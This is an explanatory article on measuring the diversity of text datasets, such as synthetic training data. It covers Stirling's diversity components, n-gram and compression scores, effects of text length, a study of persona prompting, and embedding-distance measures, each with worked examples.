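# Measuring the diversity of text datasets and its relation to model performance

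## What diversity means for a set of texts

The diversity of a text dataset is the degree to which its texts differ from one another. Researchers measure it, much as ecologists measure the diversity of species in a forest, because a large collection can contain only a few kinds of thing. Each text is called a *sample*, and may be a web page, an instruction with its answer, or a maths problem with its solution. Much of the recent interest concerns *synthetic data*, which is text that a language model generates to train or test models.

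Synthetic data is cheap but tends to be repetitive. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science in each of 200 separate conversations. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% nearly duplicated questions from the first 50. The share was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. *Invent a Dataset* (2026), which presents a tool meant to avoid this problem, also describes new outputs becoming harder to get as one prompts a single model more often. This repetition is a separate problem from the loss of diversity that occurs when models train repeatedly on generated text.

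Lingo and Chhajer used *embeddings* to identify near-duplicates. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get nearby vectors. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lingo and Chhajer set the threshold for near-duplicates at 0.85. The choice of embedding model matters as much as the threshold, since the share of near-duplicates among the packaging ideas was 0.8% with a second model.

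Such scores also need a baseline. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and found that in 79% of cases the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Using answers that Jiang's group had collected, they looked only at pairs that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang's same-request pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for this baseline, though less than the raw figure suggests.

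Developers would like to detect such narrowness before paying for a training run, but *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) lists doing so efficiently among the field's unsolved practical problems. Reading a few samples for correctness may not be enough. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares maths texts from two small generators, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. Every Qwen 3 text checked contained a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of the SmolLM2 texts had a complete solution. Even so, models trained on the SmolLM2 data performed better. The paper attributes this to "template collapse" in the Qwen 3 data, where 115 texts opened with identical words. The most common opening in the SmolLM2 data occurred three times. This explanation is plausible, but the generators differ in other ways too, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the repeated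 openings.

A model's *downstream performance* is how well it does on tests after being trained on a dataset. The training may be pretraining, the first and largest stage, or *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers so that the model follows instructions. Tests that resemble the training data are *in-distribution*, and tests that differ from it are *out-of-distribution*. For a model trained on arithmetic problems about shopping, more such problems would be in-distribution and competition geometry would be out-of-distribution. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) reviewed the work up to that year and concluded that the quality of the samples mainly improves in-distribution performance, that diversity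 mainly improves out-of-distribution performance, and that increasing either quality or diversity often reduces the other.

Studies of how diversity relates to model performance usually report a correlation. The Pearson correlation measures how closely paired values, such as each dataset's diversity score and test score, follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 for an exact falling line to 1 for an exact rising line, with 0 meaning no linear trend. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks. It equals 1 when the more diverse of any two datasets also has the higher test score, regardless of the size of the differences.

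### Variety, balance and disparity

Most current discussion of what to count when measuring diversity goes back to Stirling (2007). *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* compares how ecology, economics, energy policy and other fields use the word. Stirling argued that in all of them, diversity is a property of things that can be sorted into categories, and that it has three components. *Variety* is the number of categories, *balance* is how evenly the things are spread over them, and *disparity* is how different the categories are from one another. Increasing any one of the three while the other two stay fixed increases diversity, but none is sufficient alone.

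Stirling combined the components in one formula:

*D* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ · *p*ᵢ · *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of the dataset in categories *i* and *j*, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between those categories, and the sum includes each pair of different categories once. In this example, a dataset has 12 samples, six cake recipes and six bread recipes. Any two kinds of baking recipe are 0.2 apart, while a cake recipe and a tenancy agreement are 0.9 apart. The table changes one component of this dataset at a time.

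| Dataset | What changed | Categories | Distance | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cake, 6 bread | starting point | 2 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| 4 cake, 4 bread, 4 pie | more variety | 3 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| 10 cake, 2 bread | less balance | 2 | 0.2 | 0.028 |
| 6 cake, 6 tenancy agreements | more disparity | 2 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

The components can conflict. Stirling's example is an energy supply that draws 90% of its power from one of three very different sources. It could reasonably be called less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar sources. With shares of 90%, 5% and 5% and distances of 0.9, *D* is 0.083. An equal three-way mix scores higher only if its categories are more than about 0.25 apart, so the cake, bread and pie dataset scores lower than the lopsided one. Whether it should is a judgement about what the diversity is for. Stirling therefore added exponents to the distances and the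 shares so that users could adjust the weight of each component, and offered the result as an aid for comparing such judgements, not as a definitive index. Later critics found flaws in his unified formula, but the three components are still used, and a recent benchmark tests measures on each of them separately.

The time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected show why measuring only one component of diversity can mislead. They asked 15 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The 750 answers contained 37 different comparisons, but 80.5% of the answers included a river. Much of the variety came from 132 answers that gave several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, 11 of the 37 comparisons remained and the river's share rose to 85.1%.

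Balance also explains why a larger dataset is not always more diverse. Adding 88 cake recipes to the starting dataset brings it to 100 samples, but leaves the number of categories at two and cuts *D* from 0.050 to 0.011. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) point out in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (natural language processing) that extra data cannot reduce the number of categories, but can make an uneven spread worse.

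All of this requires someone to choose categories. If cakes, breads and pies all count as "baking", three of the four datasets above have a variety of one. Stirling observed that twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, so even a simple count depends on a decision about which differences matter. One can categorize texts by labels that come with the data, such as language or genre, let an algorithm cluster their embeddings, or treat each sample as its own category. Some kinds of variation, such as dialect, have no sharp borders, so any set of categories will misdescribe them to some extent.

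### Wording, syntax, style and meaning

A dataset can be diverse in one respect but not in another. Nguyen and Ploeger call these respects dimensions, and four of them recur in work on text: wording, syntax (how sentences are built), style and meaning.

- Pair P: "The cat chased the mouse" and "A feline pursued a rodent".
- Pair Q: "The bank raised the rate" and "The bank raised the alarm".

The sentences in P have no words in common but describe nearly the same event. Those in Q differ by a single word but describe unrelated events. A good measure of diversity in wording should therefore score P higher than Q, and a good measure of diversity in meaning should do the opposite. Measures of wording commonly use *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model splits text). The sentences in Q share the 3-gram "The bank raised",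 while those in P don't share even a 1-gram.

Neither pair varies in syntax, since all four sentences follow the pattern article, noun, verb, article, noun. Rewriting P's first sentence as "The mouse was chased by the cat" would change its syntax but not its meaning. Rewriting it as "Kitty went tearing after that mouse" would mainly change its style.

In real datasets the dimensions are often correlated, because covering more topics takes a larger vocabulary. Researchers can therefore easily measure one dimension and make claims about another. Nguyen and Ploeger cite work that uses the term "instruction diversity" but measures only how much the instructions vary in meaning, and they warn that readers will interpret the result more broadly than the measure allows. They also list dimensions that the usual measures miss, including dialect and the backgrounds of the people who wrote or labelled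 the texts. Models trained mostly on standard language often do worse on other varieties, so a dataset that covers many topics can still harm some users if it includes too few varieties of the language.

How much a change of wording matters for training seems to depend on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 educational web texts and computed the direction in which training on each would move a model's parameters. They then did the same for altered versions of the texts, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, the direction followed surface features such as language and capital letters, and the directions for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated texts. In stronger models, the two directions were similar. This suggests that as models improve, training on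 a pair like P becomes more like training on the same sentence twice. The evidence that such pairs worsen performance is less direct, because the group could not train models large enough to recognise them as duplicates. They used exact repeats instead, which they describe as a worst case.

The same researchers embedded about 190 million web documents and measured how close each one was to its nearest neighbour. As the collection grew, the distance between neighbours shrank faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a fully synthetic collection of 44 million documents, this faster shrinking began at about a tenth of the size. Removing exact duplicates does not remove this kind of redundancy.

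### Intrinsic and reference-based measures

*D* is an *intrinsic measure*, which means it can be computed from the dataset alone. A *reference-based measure* compares the dataset with a second one that serves as the standard. In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers choose a reference set they consider diverse and want their own data to be close to it. Others want their data to be far from the reference set, as when they check that generated sentences do not copy the training data.

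The two approaches can rank the same datasets in opposite orders. The mixture of cake recipes and tenancy agreements is by far the most diverse of the four datasets in the table when measured by *D*. But if the aim is a model that helps with cooking, the reference might be a cookbook with cakes, breads, soups and stews. The Jaccard index, a simple reference-based measure, divides the number of categories that two datasets share by the number that occur in either. The cake and bread dataset scores 2/4, or 0.5, while the mixture with the tenancy agreements scores 1/5, or 0.2.

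Nguyen and Ploeger note a related weakness of intrinsic measures based on similarities between samples, which show how alike the samples are but not what is missing. Comparing the dataset with the cookbook reveals that soups and stews are missing, but the result depends on what the cookbook contains. If it contained only cakes, a dataset of only cakes would get a perfect score.

### Defining diversity before measuring it

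Many dataset makers skip these choices. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse. The makers of only 52.9% of the datasets explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Some treated size as diversity. Several claimed the same kind of diversity but meant different things by it. For example, among image datasets presented as having varied weather, one distinguished nine kinds of weather and another three. Researchers have similar disagreements about text datasets. Nguyen and Ploeger cite an evaluation dataset whose makers claimed "a diverse range of text genres" but which other researchers judged "hardly diverse".

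Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy from the social sciences, where researchers routinely measure things they cannot observe directly. A curator should first define what is supposed to vary, then choose observable indicators of it, and then check that the indicators are consistent and match the definition. Downstream performance, which 48.5% of the reviewed datasets relied on for evaluation, cannot replace that last check, because a model may score higher by finding a shortcut in the data even when the data is no more diverse.

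Diversity can remain a vague term even when papers quantify it. Estève and colleagues reviewed papers from 2019 to mid-2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. They found 188 that quantified diversity, using about 80 different measures under more than 100 names. Roughly half of the measures do not fit Stirling's scheme. Simple counts of categories were used in 78 papers and average distances between pairs in 52, while only three papers measured balance on its own.

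The names of diversity measures can be misleading. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) found the sum of all pairwise distances in a dataset under the names "Max Dispersion", "DistSum" and "Remote-Clique". They also found "Remote-Clique" used for the mean of those distances. Duplicating every sample in a dataset of 12 adds nothing new, but it quadruples the sum and lowers the mean by about 4%. Two papers could therefore both report a Remote-Clique score for the doubled dataset, one showing a large gain in diversity and the other a small loss.

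## Counting words, phrases and repetition

The oldest way to put a number on the diversity of texts is to count their words. Linguists call the different words in a text its *types* and the running words, repeats included, its *tokens*. (A token in this sense is a whole word, not one of the fragments into which a language model splits text.) The *type-token ratio* is

TTR = number of types / number of tokens

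"The cat chased the mouse" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice, so its type-token ratio is 0.8. A text that never repeats a word has a ratio of 1, and repetition lowers the ratio towards 0.

*Distinct-n* extends the idea from single words to n-grams. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, a study of chatbots whose most probable reply was "I don't know" whether a user asked for their name, their age or what they were doing. The usual formula is

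Distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Pair P from the previous section ("The cat chased the mouse" and "A feline pursued a rodent") contains ten words, of which eight are different, so its Distinct-1 is 8/10. Pair Q ("The bank raised the rate" and "The bank raised the alarm") also contains ten words, but only five are different, so it scores 5/10. For Distinct-2, each sentence contributes four 2-grams. All eight in P are different, so P scores 8/8. Three of the 2-grams in Q occur twice, so Q scores 5/8. Both measures therefore rate the two paraphrases as more diverse than the two sentences about unrelated events.

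The denominator varies between papers. Li and colleagues divided the number of different 2-grams by the number of words, so under their definition P's Distinct-2 is 8/10. *ReviewAgents* (2025), a paper on machine-written peer reviews, divides by the number of n-grams. The two versions give nearly the same value for long texts but can differ noticeably for datasets of short questions. Some papers report the complement, the share of n-grams that are repeats, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (Nguyen, 2021) calls seq-rep-n. Others combine n-grams of several lengths. To compute its n-gram diversity score, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) joins all the texts into one string and adds up the ratios for n-grams of one to four words, so the maximum is 4. P scores 3.80 and Q scores 2.77.

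Distinct-n measures variety but ignores balance. If ten words contain five types, Distinct-1 is 0.5 whether each type occurs twice or one of them occurs six times. *N-gram entropy* separates these cases:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*g*) · log₂ *p*(*g*)

Here *p*(*g*) is the fraction of the dataset's n-grams that are *g*, and the sum is over distinct n-grams. The even spread has an entropy of 2.32 bits and the lopsided one has 1.77 bits. Neither measure includes disparity, the third of Stirling's components, so "cat" and "feline" count as two different words, just as "cat" and "alarm" do.

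### Overlap between samples

Another group of measures compares the samples with one another. Zhu and colleagues proposed the best known of them, *Self-BLEU*, in *Texygen* (2018), a platform for evaluating text generators. It adapts BLEU, a score that researchers devised to compare a machine translation with a human one. For n-grams of up to four words,

BLEU = *b* · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^¼

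where *p*ₖ is the share of the text's *k*-grams that also occur in the reference text, and *b* is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. Self-BLEU takes each sample in turn, uses the other samples as the references, and averages the results. In pair Q, each sentence shares four of its five words with the other, three of its four 2-grams, two of its three 3-grams and one of its two 4-grams. The product of these shares is 0.2, and its fourth root is 0.67. The sentences in P have no words in common, so their Self-BLEU is 0.

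Self-BLEU scores depend heavily on the longest n-gram included. In *Texygen*, one early generator scored 0.916 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.408 with n-grams of up to five. The ranking of generators can also change. LeakGAN, another early generator, appeared less diverse than TextGAN when the longest n-gram had two, four or five words, but more diverse when it had three. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites work in which Self-BLEU failed to detect mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of output.

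*Self-repetition* targets longer phrases that recur across samples. For each sample, one looks up every 4-gram, counts the other samples that contain it, and adds up these counts. The score is the average over the *N* samples of the logarithm of that sum plus one:

SR = (1/*N*) · Σ log(1 + Σ *N*ᵢ)

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of other samples containing the *i*-th 4-gram of a sample. The logarithm keeps a few samples that share 4-grams with many others from dominating the average. In Q, "the bank raised the" occurs in both sentences, so each sentence contributes log 2.

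| Measure | Pair P (same meaning) | Pair Q (different meanings) | Direction of more diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | higher |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.63 | higher |
| Word entropy | 2.92 bits | 2.12 bits | higher |
| 2-gram entropy | 3.00 bits | 2.25 bits | higher |
| Self-BLEU, up to 4-grams | 0 | 0.67 | lower |
| Self-repetition, 4-grams | 0 | 0.69 | lower |

All six measures rank the paraphrases as more diverse.

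### Compression

Compression programs save space by exploiting repetition, so the amount of space they save is itself a measure of redundancy. To compute the *compression ratio*, one joins all the samples into one file and compresses it, usually with gzip:

CR = original size / compressed size

A file that gzip shrinks from 100 kilobytes to 40 has a compression ratio of 2.5. Gzip replaces a string with a short pointer when the same string occurred earlier, so unlike Distinct-n, the ratio does not require choosing a phrase length. But gzip searches only the preceding 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 English words. The ratio therefore depends on the order of the samples, and two near-copies at opposite ends of a large dataset barely raise it.

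All of these measures can miss repetition in syntax. Shaib and colleagues had language models summarise 500 news articles and found the same sentence pattern in 37 of the summaries by Flan-T5, a Google model. One began "Charles Collins, a 28-year-old man, saved" and another "Lynn Fast, a 21-year-old mother, claimed", which share only the word "a". To detect such patterns, one can replace every word with its part of speech (article, singular noun, past-tense verb and so on) and compress the sequence of tags. Shaib and colleagues used a standard set of 36 tags and called this measure CR:POS. The four sentences in P and Q all have the same tag sequence, so by this measure both pairs are pure repetition of a single pattern.

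Papers differ in whether a higher score means more or less diversity, so readers have to check each one. Shaib's group describes the compression ratio in words as compressed size over original size, but its formula and tables use the reverse. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of synthetic training data, marks lower ratios as more diverse in its tables, but its appendix states that lower ratios mean more redundancy. The tables are correct, because one dataset has a ratio of 19.2 and compression does not make a file of prose 19 times larger. A ratio well above 1 is always original size over compressed size, so lower is more diverse. Self-BLEU normally falls as diversity rises, but *ReviewAgents* reports an "Inverse Self-BLEU" that rises with it.

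Absolute Self-BLEU values can't be compared across papers either. They range from 0.41 to 0.97 in *Texygen* but never exceed 0.05 for the news summaries. The papers use different texts and also calculate the score differently. *Texygen* compares each text with all the others at once, so a phrase counts as a match if it occurs in any other text. Shaib and colleagues compare texts in pairs, and most pairs of summaries describe unrelated events.

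### Why longer texts score as less diverse

The first hundred words of a text are mostly new, but later ones increasingly repeat earlier ones. Heaps' law describes this regularity:

*V* = *K* · *N*^β

In the equation *V* = *K* · *N*^β, *V* is the number of types, *N* is the number of tokens, and *K* and β are constants fitted to the text, with β below 1. Dividing by *N* gives a type-token ratio of *K* · *N*^(β−1), which falls as *N* grows. With *K* = 30 and β = 0.5, a collection of 10,000 tokens has 3,000 types and a ratio of 0.30. A collection of a million tokens has ten times as many types, 30,000, but a ratio of only 0.03.

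Linguists have devised several corrections. The *moving-average type-token ratio* computes the ratio in a window of fixed length, say 50 words, moves the window along one word at a time, and averages the results. *vocd-D* draws many random samples of 35 to 50 words from the text, computes the average ratio at each sample size *n*, and finds the value of *D* for which this curve fits best:

TTR = (*D*/*n*) · (√(1 + 2*n*/*D*) − 1)

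A higher *D* means a more varied vocabulary. For samples of 50 words, a *D* of 50 corresponds to a ratio of 0.73 and a *D* of 100 to a ratio of 0.83. *HD-D* replaces the random draws with an exact calculation. It is the ratio one would get on average from 42 words drawn at random from the text without replacement:

HD-D = (1/42) · Σ [1 − C(*N* − *f*ᵢ, 42) / C(*N*, 42)]

Here *f*ᵢ is the number of times word *i* occurs among the text's *N* words, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Each term in the sum is the probability that the draw includes word *i* at least once. With draws of five words instead of 42, pair P scores 0.91 and pair Q scores 0.71.

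These corrections work better for studying vocabulary than for studying redundancy in a dataset. Copying a 200-word text a thousand times leaves all three scores nearly unchanged, because a 50-word window rarely includes the same part of the text from two copies, and random draws depend only on how frequent each word is. Random draws also break up phrases, so a recurring template affects vocd-D and HD-D only through the words in it.

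Cutting all the samples to the same length avoids this problem and works with any measure. Shaib and colleagues did this for one set of news articles and their summaries, cutting every text about an article to the length of the shortest one. The models date from 2022 and 2023, but the effect is arithmetic, so it does not depend on their age.

| Source | Average words | CR, full texts | CR, equal lengths |
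|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 310 | 2.51 | 2.16 |
| Human summaries | 21 | 2.28 | 2.23 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 62 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| StableLM summaries | 109 | 2.75 | 2.34 |
| Flan-T5 summaries | 21 | 2.67 | 2.49 |

On the full texts, the journalists' articles appear more repetitive than GPT-4's summaries, and StableLM appears the least diverse source. At equal lengths, the articles are the most diverse and Flan-T5 is the least. GPT-4's summaries also appear less diverse than the human summaries on the full texts, but at equal lengths this difference disappears in this measure. It remains in CR:POS, where GPT-4 scores 5.43 and the human summaries 5.31.

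Truncation can also change how training datasets rank by compression ratio. Among five collections of instructions that Shaib and colleagues compared, Dolly had the lowest ratio and Open Assistant the third lowest, but they swapped places after truncation. The ratio of Unnatural Instructions, most of which a language model wrote, rose from 4.2 to 6.0, probably because its texts are most formulaic at the start. The drawback of truncation is that it discards the later parts of longer texts, whether repetitive or varied.

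Tang and colleagues applied a strict version of this control when comparing methods for turning a small set of documents into a much larger training set by having a model rewrite each document many times. For each of five source articles, they took 105 rewritings per method, left out any shorter than 100 words and cut the rest to exactly 100. On articles from Wikipedia, the average compression ratio was 4.2 for the most diverse method, 5.1 for plain rephrasing, 9.0 for question-and-answer pairs and 19.2 for SEAL, a method that trains the generator by reinforcement learning. Every set contained the same number of words, so length cannot explain a gap of this size. However, the scores cover only the first 100 words of each rewriting and exclude rewritings shorter than that.

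No correction for length is necessary when the texts already have similar lengths. Shaib and colleagues reanalysed texts that people had written alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The texts averaged 375, 372 and 370 words, and their compression ratios were 2.90, 2.94 and 3.06. The texts written with InstructGPT were therefore slightly more uniform, for reasons other than length.

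### Which scores are worth reporting

Many of these measures carry nearly the same information. Shaib and colleagues computed nine of them on summaries by six models and on the matching human texts. The nine include measures already described and two *homogenization scores*, which average the similarity of all pairs of texts. One uses ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The other uses BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, so synonyms can count as similar.

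The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the other scores, and the researchers concluded that it captures the information in all variants of the type-token ratio. They recommend reporting a small set of scores that correlate only weakly with one another: the two compression ratios, self-repetition, Self-BLEU and homogenization with BERTScore.

A low correlation is a weak reason to include a score, however, because a score that hardly responds to anything will also have low correlations with other scores. BERTScore homogenization ranged only from 0.67 to 0.70 across the sources in one of the two news collections, and it showed no difference between human and model texts in either collection once the researchers had accounted for length. They say it may not be useful for this purpose. Self-BLEU was at or near zero for most sources. CR:POS showed the most differences between human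 and model texts, so it and self-repetition are the better-supported scores in the set.

Every score should be reported with the average length of the texts. The correlation between a score and the number of words was 0.90 for self-repetition, 0.87 for the compression ratio, 0.58 for BERTScore homogenization and 0.24 for Self-BLEU. It was also high for HD-D (0.86) and the moving-average ratio (0.79), which are supposed to correct for length. There are too few sources to tell whether length itself affects the scores or whether the models that wrote the most also had the most repetitive vocabulary.

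Compression also takes less computation because it processes each text once, while self-BLEU and the homogenization scores compare every pair of texts. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, from about 125,000 pairs for 500 texts to 1.25 billion for 50,000. Shaib and colleagues estimated that these scores would take between 48 and 800 hours to compute for roughly 50,000 instructions, and left them out.

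### A test of persona prompting

Developers often try to diversify synthetic data by asking a model to write from the perspectives of many different people. PersonaHub, a large collection of model-written character descriptions, exists for this purpose. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested this approach in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, using most of the recommended scores.

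They first compared instructions written by people with instructions that models had written on behalf of personas. The synthetic instructions were less diverse on all five scores. Compression ratios were 2.47 and 2.58 for the human datasets, No Robots and Dolly, and 2.84 and 3.20 for the synthetic ones, from PersonaHub and Tülu 3. Self-repetition was 2.95 and 4.10 for the human datasets and 5.73 and 6.96 for the synthetic ones. The researchers report no control for length in this comparison, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

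Their second experiment tested whether detailed personas lead to more varied answers. They took 100 creative writing prompts from Dolly and 100 personas from PersonaHub, such as a PR manager who knows about publicity strategy and influencers' press releases. A coarse version of each persona kept only the first clause, such as "a PR manager". Each model answered every prompt as every persona and with no persona. In half of the conditions, the prompt also set a word limit based on the length of the human answer. The researchers repeatedly drew sets of 100 answers, one per prompt, with the personas assigned at random, and averaged the scores.

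| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B: CR | Llama-3.3-70B: CR:POS | DeepSeek-V3: CR | DeepSeek-V3: CR:POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 5.73 | 2.36 | 5.50 |
| Coarse persona | 2.71 | 5.41 | 2.30 | 5.01 |
| Fine-grained persona | 2.71 | 5.38 | 2.27 | 4.90 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.57 | 5.16 | 2.29 | 4.95 |
| Coarse persona, word limit | 2.51 | 5.06 | 2.24 | 4.78 |
| Fine-grained persona, word limit | 2.51 | 5.04 | 2.20 | 4.71 |

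Giving a model a persona increases diversity somewhat, mostly in syntax, but making the persona more detailed adds almost nothing. For Llama, coarse and fine-grained personas have the same compression ratio, and for DeepSeek they differ by 0.03 or 0.04. In the published version, Kambhatla and colleagues concluded that fine-grained detail brings minimal gains compared with a word limit. Some of the gain from the limit is presumably due to the length effect again, since shorter answers leave less room for repetition. Comparing coarse and fine-grained personas under the same limit is therefore more informative.

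Two other results complicate the claim that personas increase diversity. Self-repetition in Llama's answers rose from 1.89 without a persona to 2.50 with a fine-grained one, so the model reused more long phrases across its answers. It also rose in the two smaller Llama models and fell only in DeepSeek. The paper reports that larger models benefit more, but the compression ratio doesn't show this trend. Without a word limit, a fine-grained persona lowered the ratio by 0.12 in a Llama model with one billion parameters and by 0.09 in DeepSeek, which has 685 billion.

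### Templates, near-copies and paraphrases

Measures of wording are most useful for finding templates and near-copies, because one can check the result by looking at the repeated strings. For example, StableLM used the phrase "The article also notes that" 41 times in its 500 summaries, and anyone can search for that phrase, judge whether it matters and remove it. SEAL's compression ratio of 19.2 is hard to explain without massive copying.

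A good score is much weaker evidence of diversity than a bad score is of repetition. Asked for day trips near San Francisco, Llama recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles away, whether it was given no persona, a coarse one or a fine-grained one. The answer with the fine-grained persona mentioned influencers and photographs, which added new words to the dataset but no new destination. Even without a persona, DeepSeek's answers had a lower compression ratio than the human answers, which means their text was less repetitive but cannot show that they contained more ideas.

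Kambhatla and colleagues separately measured how similar DeepSeek's answers were in content. With the word limit, answers to the same prompt from a coarse and a fine-grained persona had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. This average is weak evidence by itself, because any two answers to the same prompt are fairly similar. However, the similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts (a Spearman correlation of 0.36), which the researchers take to mean that a detailed instruction overrides the persona.

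Optimizing for different wording can produce paraphrases instead of new content. When Li and colleagues added a method that favours replies with little overlap, it produced replies such as "I haven't a clue" alongside "I don't know". The method increased lexical diversity but not the range of meanings, and performance did not improve. Lexical scores also had weak or even negative correlations with performance in later experiments that trained models on different datasets.

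Bad text can also score well on these measures. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would get a nearly perfect Distinct-2. Li and colleagues compared several systems on Twitter conversations. An older one based on statistical translation had nearly twice the Distinct-1 of their own best model (0.098 against 0.051), but its replies matched human replies the least of all the systems tested.

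## Distances between text embeddings

Unlike word counts, distances between embeddings can reflect how close two texts are in meaning.

An embedding model splits a text into tokens, computes a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it, and usually averages these into one vector for the whole text. MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and widely used model, produces 384 numbers per text. Most such models accept a limited number of tokens and cut off the rest, so the vector for a long document would reflect only its opening. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that has 22 embedding-based measures and can split long texts into chunks, embed each chunk and average the results. A drawback of averaging is that the vector for a document about two subjects ends up somewhere between them.

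The next step is to compute the distance between every pair of texts, usually the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. Suppose three texts have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The distance is 0.2 between the first and second, 0.4 between the second and third, and 1 between the first and third. A dataset of 10,000 texts has nearly 50 million such distances, and there are many ways to reduce them to one score.

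### Seven measures of spread

*Mean pairwise distance*, the most common choice for text, is the average over all pairs:

MPD = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) · Σ *d*ᵢⱼ

Here *n* is the number of texts, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between texts *i* and *j*, and the sum includes each pair once. The three texts above score 0.53. The measure reflects the dataset's overall spread.

*Chamfer distance* uses only each text's nearest neighbour, so it reflects local spacing:

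Chamfer = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ minⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

The *minimum spanning tree* is the shortest set of links that connects all the texts. One links the closest pair, then keeps adding the shortest link that joins two unconnected groups. For *n* texts this takes *n* − 1 links, and the score is their total length. In the example, the links of 0.2 and 0.4 give a length of 0.6. Texts within a tight cluster add little to the length, while each gap between clusters adds a long link.

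*Cluster inertia* measures the spread that remains within clusters. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into *K* clusters, and the score adds up the squared distance from each embedding **e**ᵢ to the average **μ** of its cluster:

Inertia = Σ ‖**e**ᵢ − **μ**‖²

The user has to choose *K*, and because k-means starts from random positions, the score can vary between runs.

The remaining three measures concern volume. The *radius* is the geometric mean of the standard deviations σ₁ to σ_d of the embeddings' *d* coordinates:

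Radius = (σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_d)^(1/*d*)

If one coordinate is the same for every text, the radius is zero, however much the texts differ in the other coordinates. The radius also does not account for relations between coordinates, so texts at two opposite corners of a square get the same radius as texts at all four corners.

The *log-determinant* does take these relations into account. Two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity *s* span a parallelogram whose squared area is 1 − *s*². For the first two texts above, that is 0.36, and for two identical texts it is 0. For more texts, the determinant of the similarity matrix *S* gives the squared volume of the corresponding higher-dimensional shape:

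LogDet = log det(*S* + ε*I*)

When there are more texts than dimensions, this volume is always zero. To keep the logarithm finite, Su and colleagues add ε*I* to the matrix, where *I* is the identity matrix and ε is one millionth.

The *convex hull volume* is the volume of the smallest region without dents that contains all the embeddings. It depends only on the outermost texts. Because the calculation is intractable in 384 dimensions, Su's group first reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbours close together. The resulting score is an area, and it is affected by the reduction, which distorts many of the original distances.

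### A worked example on a line

A set of texts that contains duplicates can have the same mean pairwise distance as a set of the same size that has none. For example, suppose each text is a point on a line, and the distance between two texts is the difference between their positions. Set A, {0, 0, 3, 3}, has two different texts and a copy of each. Set B, {0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6}, has four different texts. In each set, the six pairwise distances add up to 12, so their mean is 2.

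| Measure | Aspect of spread | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | overall spread | 2 | 2 |
| Chamfer distance | spacing between neighbours | 0 | 1.2 |
| Spanning tree length | spacing and gaps between groups | 3 | 3.6 |
| Inertia, one cluster | spread around the overall centre | 9 | 7.2 |
| Inertia, two clusters | spread within groups | 0 | 1.44 |
| Radius | spread per coordinate | 1.50 | 1.34 |
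| Log-determinant | volume spanned | −26.2 | −0.29 |
| Convex hull (a length here) | outer extent | 3 | 3.6 |

(Cosine similarity does not work on a line, so the log-determinant here uses *e* to the power of minus the distance.)

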